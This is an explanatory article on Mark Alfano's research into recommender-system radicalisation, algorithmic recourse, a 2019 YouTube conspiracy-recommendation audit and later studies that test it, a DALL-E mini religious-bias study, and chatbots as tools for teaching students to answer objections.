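Another proposal, which the paper takes from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, is to train users in intellectual virtues. Heersmink found that Google answered "What happened to the dinosaurs" with a creationist passage, which a careful user would have checked against other sources. But the paper quotes the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini's view that people who most lack intellectual virtue are the least likely to pay attention to good examples. If she is right, training would help these people least. Limits on suggestions avoid this problem because they affect all users, whatever their character. They also fit better with Alfano's earlier view that few people have such virtues.

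Some scholars think all this blames the wrong party. The paper cites Femi Richard Omotoyinbo, who argued in 2014 that the internet user "is the criminal" and the internet "a guiltless accomplice". One reason to agree is that a huge number of people see suggested videos and very few become violent, so something about the individual must matter a great deal. Alfano and colleagues answer with the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that a technology can favour some political relationships over others, and add that radicalisation has no single cause. They can accept that users are responsible for what they do, because a court can hold a murderer fully responsible while a regulator asks whether designing the technology differently would lead to fewer murders.

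Brown is more optimistic about recommender systems, which he thinks can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. But users may draw false conclusions about themselves if they don't know why the system suggested something. Brown therefore wants systems that users can control and that explain their suggestions. Such systems would also make it easier to reject the first step of seduction, because a user who sees that a suggestion came from one idle click has little reason to think it reveals anything about them.

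### Algorithmic recourse

Alfano's other main contribution from this period is about systems that make decisions rather than suggestions. He wrote *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah. They say that people have recourse if they can get unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies reversed, and know that they generally can.

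Suppose a woman needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support her family. If an automated system refuses the loan, the whole plan fails, and she can't make a new one unless she knows what would change the result. Computer scientists call a set of changes that would reverse the decision a "flipset". She needs to know how to improve her finances if she defaulted on earlier loans, or how to appeal if she repaid them and the lender's records are wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore want the refusal notice to offer both options. It should also set a deadline, and if she meets the conditions by then, she should get the loan even if the rules for others have changed.

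The changes must also be ones she can make. Earlier researchers had counted opening a savings account as something applicants can do, but an undocumented immigrant may not be able to. If even the easiest route is too hard, the notice should say so, because otherwise she may blame herself for failing to take it.

The paper uses university admissions to show how to compare different routes. An imaginary university admits applicants if

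0.5 × (SAT score ÷ 1500) + 0.5 × (grade average ÷ 3) ≥ 1.

A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is below the required 1. She can reach 1 by raising her SAT score by 300 points or her grade average by 0.6. If raising the average by 0.1 takes as much work as gaining 10 SAT points, raising it by 0.6 takes as much as gaining 60, a fifth of the work of gaining 300. (Because of an arithmetic error, the paper gives 600 instead of 60 and so recommends retaking the test.) But students differ in which of the two they find easier, so the authors suggest offering several options when the system doesn't know which is easier for a given student.

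They give two arguments for why recourse matters so much. The first is that people can make long-term plans only if they trust that they will be able to recover from setbacks. Many have little room for error. In a survey by the US Federal Reserve, 46% of adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. They also draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods are valuable because they would still be there if things went differently. Friendship, for example, is worth less if the friend would leave as soon as you got into trouble. In the same way, recourse gives people peace of mind even if they never use it.

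The second argument is Kantian. It grounds human dignity in people's capacity to choose their own goals and direct their own lives, which is difficult under rules they can't understand or do anything about. Neither argument shows that everyone should eventually get a favourable decision. One of the paper's examples is a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only remedy may be risky surgery. People in such cases are owed something closer to an honest explanation.

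Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect some readers to object that recourse distracts from the real problem, that so many people live one bad decision away from disaster. It may also make more work for those with the least time and money. They reply that society can address both problems, and that the rich already have recourse, since they can hire lawyers to fight parking tickets and use connections to get jobs. This is a good reason to spread recourse more evenly, but it doesn't make recourse less work to use. Letting relatives or other representatives act on someone's behalf, as they propose, would help.

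More recently, in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Emily Sullivan (Alfano's former colleague at Delft) and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that explaining decisions by telling people what they could change has ethical downsides, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. For instance, a refused borrower might learn that she would get the loan if she had one fewer credit card, but not whether the lender has any good reason to care about that.

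## What have his studies of YouTube and other online systems found, and how well do they hold up?

Alfano's main study of an online system found that in 2019 YouTube recommended conspiracy theories to a simulated viewer who started from topics such as fitness and natural foods. But these recommendations were common for only one of the six topics, and people who search for that topic may already want something similar. Later studies mostly agree that YouTube can lead people to such material, but the effects are clearest for accounts that already watch it.

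### The YouTube study

The 2018 paper on technological seduction described a hypothetical person's path from a Google search to a white supremacist video. In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, published two years later, Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues checked whether such paths exist in real recommendations.

They begin with Buckey Wolfe, who killed his brother with a sword in January 2019 and told the police he had thought his brother was a lizard. The videos Wolfe had liked on YouTube suggest that over a few years his interests moved from music to martial arts, fitness and firearms, then to far-right politics and conspiracy theories. They took three of their starting topics from this list and added a fourth, "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro. Since all four seemed stereotypically male and right-wing, they also included natural foods and tiny houses, which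 they associated with anti-capitalism and concern for the environment.

Alfano designed the study and wrote most of the paper. Amir Ebrahimi Fard, then at Delft, wrote the code that collected the data, and Colin Klein analysed the transcripts. Alfano, J. Adam Carter and Peter Clutton, of the Australian National University, rated the videos.

The team used a modified version of a program by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, and chose five search terms for each topic. For each term, the program collected the top five search results, then the top five recommendations for each of those, and so on for five levels. This gives 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 videos per term, or 117,150 for all thirty terms, though the number of different videos was smaller because YouTube often recommends the same video more than once. The program ran for five weeks in August and September 2019, using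 an account that had no history and appeared to be in St. Louis, Missouri.

There were too many videos to watch, so the team selected 100 per topic. They used the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages to find the videos that a viewer clicking on recommendations at random would reach most often. The 2018 paper had described attractors only by analogy, and this method was a way to find them in data.

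The three raters gave a video 1 if it contained no conspiracy theory, 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence or try to influence its subject, and 3 if it also claimed that these forces systematically distort the evidence about their actions or existence. Alfano and colleagues think the third kind is especially dangerous, because believers can dismiss any evidence against the theory as fabricated. Each video received the rating that most raters gave it. All three raters disagreed on 14 of the 600 videos, and for each of these a member of the team watched the video again and decided.

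The table shows how many of the videos received a 2 or a 3, next to the ranking the team registered in advance.

| Topic | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Share with a conspiracy theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurus | 1 (tied) | 1 | 47.5% |
| Natural foods | 3 | 2 | 11.5% |
| Firearms | 1 (tied) | 3 | 9.6% |
| Fitness | 5 | 4 | 7.2% |
| Martial arts | 4 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Tiny houses | 6 | 6 | 3.0% |

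These shares exclude videos that had disappeared before the team could watch them. YouTube most often removes videos for breaking its rules, so including the missing videos might have made the shares somewhat higher.

### How much do these numbers show?

Alfano and colleagues consider their prediction "largely borne out". They were right about the top and bottom of the list, but they had expected firearms to tie with gurus, whose share was about five times as large. The order of the other topics means little, because natural foods and firearms differ by only about two videos, and the shares for martial arts and tiny houses each correspond to about three.

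The 47.5% figure for gurus is striking but hard to interpret. Someone who searches for Jordan Peterson has already chosen a controversial speaker, and the five guru searches led to much the same set of videos. So the figure may mostly reflect what Peterson and similar speakers say, rather than what YouTube recommends to people who came for something else.

The results for natural foods are better evidence for Alfano's view, even though the share is much lower. The most-recommended videos for this topic included a documentary about the pyramids and a video about interstellar travel. Klein's analysis of the transcripts also found that these videos shared a set of fringe scientific ideas more than any advice about food. Presumably few people who search for natural foods are looking for videos like these.

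The ratings are another weak point. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, was 0.445, which is usually considered moderate (0 means raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree). The definition of a 2 is also very broad. A video about food companies lobbying over dietary guidelines would seem to qualify, although such lobbying is common and can be explained without a conspiracy theory. And the raters were three of the authors, who had predicted that gurus would rank highest and could easily tell which videos were about gurus.

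The study also provides little evidence of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations get worse the longer someone watches. Severe conspiracy theories turned up for several topics at the first level, which Alfano and colleagues count as search results, but at deeper levels they all came from a single topic. Alfano and colleagues see a rabbit hole for gurus because almost all the videos that first turned up at the fifth level came from guru searches, but this was just as true of the videos without conspiracy theories.

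Alfano and his colleagues admit several other limits. They call their result a how-possibly explanation, and say they don't know how many real users follow these paths, or whether any do. Wolfe might have become an extremist without YouTube. They had no neutral baseline, so they can't say whether YouTube promotes conspiracy theories more than another system would. The YouTube account they used had no history, while YouTube normally knows a good deal about its users. YouTube also changes its system constantly, so the study describes it only as it was at the time.

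They go too far in saying that their research supports the claim that an earlier change to the algorithm shifted it towards longer and more conspiratorial videos. To show this, they would have needed data from before the change.

Other writers sometimes claim even more for the study. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites it as evidence that YouTube promotes extremist content and that recommendations create filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their existing views. But Alfano and colleagues did not measure extremism, and they used an account without a history, which is not much use for studying filter bubbles.

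### Later tests

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, searched the literature in late 2020 and found 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content, such as extremism, misinformation or videos unsafe for children. Fourteen of the studies, including Alfano's, found that they do. Seven had mixed results, and two found that they do not.

This support is weaker than it looks, because the review counts every study equally, whatever its quality. It also counts a study as positive if YouTube recommends other problematic videos to someone already watching one, which is much easier to show than a path from fitness videos to conspiracy theories. Only four of the 23 studies took account of personalisation.

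In one of the studies with mixed results, Chaslot and two colleagues tracked recommendations over time. They found that YouTube was recommending fewer conspiracy videos than before, though people who started from one could still get more. Alfano's snapshot may therefore have started to go out of date fairly quickly.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, using 100,000 automated accounts, or "sock puppets". They trained each account by having it watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The account then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. To score a video, the team looked at people who had tweeted about it and counted how often they followed well-known partisans on Twitter. If 90 of those follows were of right-wing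 figures and 10 were of left-wing figures, the score would be (90 − 10) ÷ (90 + 10) = 0.8, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

For the very-right accounts, the average score rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, but this is weak evidence against a rabbit hole because the average covers only videos that already scored at least 0.6, so it had little room to rise. The score also measures how partisan a video's audience is, so a video from a mainstream politician could score as high as one from an extremist. Very-right videos became 37% more common along the way for these accounts, while there was no comparable increase for very-left accounts.

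Haroon and colleagues also measured the share of recommendations that came from a list of problematic channels. It rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36% of the accounts came across at least one such channel. The list is broad and includes socialist channels as well as white nationalist ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Alfano's, since they cover all recommendations rather than the top 100 for topics chosen partly because they seemed risky. But they suggest that conspiracy theories and extremism made up a small part of what YouTube recommended to most people.

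The results are different for people who seek out conspiracy theories. For *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (2023), Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx played 15 videos on each of 20 logged-in accounts in May 2021. They played only ordinary videos on five accounts, and conspiracy videos chosen in different ways on the others. After each video, they checked the top 20 recommendations on the account's homepage.

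The share of conspiracy videos was 18.7 percentage points higher for accounts that watched random conspiracy videos than for the ordinary accounts, and 35.5 points higher for accounts that mostly chose them from their own homepage. When the researchers switched these accounts to ordinary videos, the recommendations were much slower to change back. This fits the feedback loop that the 2018 paper described. But the researchers had the accounts pick conspiracy videos on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that YouTube draws in people who had no interest in them.

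Studies of real viewers support the same conclusion. Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe one in which people installed software that recorded what they watched. About 9% saw a video from an extremist channel. People who scored high on racial resentment accounted for 90% of the combined views of extremist channels and a wider group of "alternative" channels. Another study found a growing far-right audience but no evidence that recommendations had caused the growth.

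YouTube may still change some people's beliefs. *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (Matthias, Benn and Harkin, 2025) draws on interviews from 2020 with four former conspiracy theorists. Loneliness and major life events had helped draw them in, and the online community then gave them a sense of identity that made it hard to leave. Four people can't show how common this is, but their accounts suggest that a recommendation matters most when someone is already looking for company or an explanation. YouTube had about two billion monthly users when Alfano's paper came out, so even a very rare effect could involve many people.

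The data in these studies are from 2022 or earlier, so they can't settle how YouTube's system behaves now.

Alfano and colleagues want YouTube to stop playing the next video by default, give independent researchers data and money, and spend more on fact-checking. In *Designed to Seduce*, Tollon (2021) discusses their study while arguing that technology is never neutral, because its design encourages some actions. Autoplay is a good example. Turning it off would help passive viewers like the one Alfano's team simulated, but probably not people who click on conspiracy videos themselves, who are the subject of most of the later evidence.

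For users, the paper recommends intellectual virtues, including humility. It cites a 2019 study by Meyer in which people who scored higher on Alfano's humility questionnaire were less likely to believe fake news and conspiracy theories. This gives the questionnaire some support, but it doesn't show that teaching people humility would protect them from such beliefs.

### Networks and Twitter

Alfano has also studied how people pass information to one another. Someone with many sources may still be badly informed if the sources all repeat each other. In "Vulnerability in social epistemic networks" (2020), Alfano, Emily Sullivan and their colleagues therefore defined a measure of how well placed a person is to hear from independent sources. They found that few people in social media discussions of controversial topics were well placed.

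In 2022 Klein, Alfano and others published an analysis of about 118 million tweets about Black Lives Matter, posted over two years. Activists were better at attracting attention quickly, while right-wing accounts posted at a steadier, more moderate rate, largely in reaction to their opponents. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, a right-wing description of the protesters as terrorists became more firmly established. The tweets show how each side talked about the movement, but not whether either persuaded anyone.

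### Generative AI

In a 2024 study designed much like the YouTube study, Alfano and four co-authors examined the image generator DALL-E mini, a free, open-source counterpart to OpenAI's DALL-E. They combined five adjectives (devout, pious, holy, religious and spiritual) with twelve nouns, such as "girl" and "people", and in August 2022 generated ten images for each of the 60 combinations. Three of the five researchers judged which religion, if any, each of the 600 images showed.

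They were interested in what Roland Barthes called "exnomination", when a dominant group seems so normal that nobody needs to name it. If a program draws a Christian whenever someone asks for a religious person, it treats Christianity as the default. They predicted that Christians would be recognisable more often than members of other religions.

The results partly supported this. Christianity was the most common recognisable religion for three of the five adjectives, but many images showed no particular religion. "Devout" people often looked like members of pop groups or college fraternities, perhaps because the program treated "devout" as "devoted". Muslims appeared less often than their share of the world's population would suggest. Alfano and his co-authors argue that if such images become common, they could change what people regard as normal.

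Christianity is the world's largest religion and all the prompts were in English, so some lead for Christianity is unsurprising. DALL-E mini was also crude even by 2022 standards and often distorted faces. The results are weak evidence about image generators in 2026.

Alfano is more hopeful about chatbots in education. He and Olya Kudina of Delft edited a collection on language models for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. McCarty (2025) announced the collection to other scholars in *LLMs and their bullshit potential*. In *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) argue that chatbots can help students learn to anticipate and answer objections. A student might give a chatbot a draft essay and ask for counterarguments, then work out which ones are good and revise the essay.

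They explain the benefit with an image from Plato, who thought that true opinions run away unless we tie them down with reasons. Someone who has already answered the main objections to a belief is less likely to abandon it when challenged. They argue that chatbots are well suited to this because chatbots tend to produce the most common objections, which are the ones people most need to be able to answer.

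Brian Ballsun-Stanton, Alfano's colleague at Macquarie, compares ChatGPT to a drunk tutor who always sounds sure and is usually right. Kudina and colleagues say that its mistakes can even be useful, since students learn from finding out why an objection fails. But this only works if students can tell a bad objection from a good one. Kudina and colleagues accept this, and say that language models are most valuable to people who already know a lot about the subject. They want students to learn to write critical essays before using a chatbot.

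The weakest students may therefore get the least out of it. The paper describes a critical thinking class in which many low-effort assignments had exactly the same structure and the same flaws, because students typed nearly identical requests into the free version of ChatGPT.

The evidence in favour comes from Kudina and colleagues' own teaching. Kudina's students, for example, used chatbots to prepare for debates and found that some of the academic references they produced were fake. Kudina and colleagues admit such examples are inconclusive and call for formal evaluation. They also hope students who practise on a chatbot will become more willing to challenge their classmates. A study could test this by comparing these students with others who had spent the same time arguing with each other.
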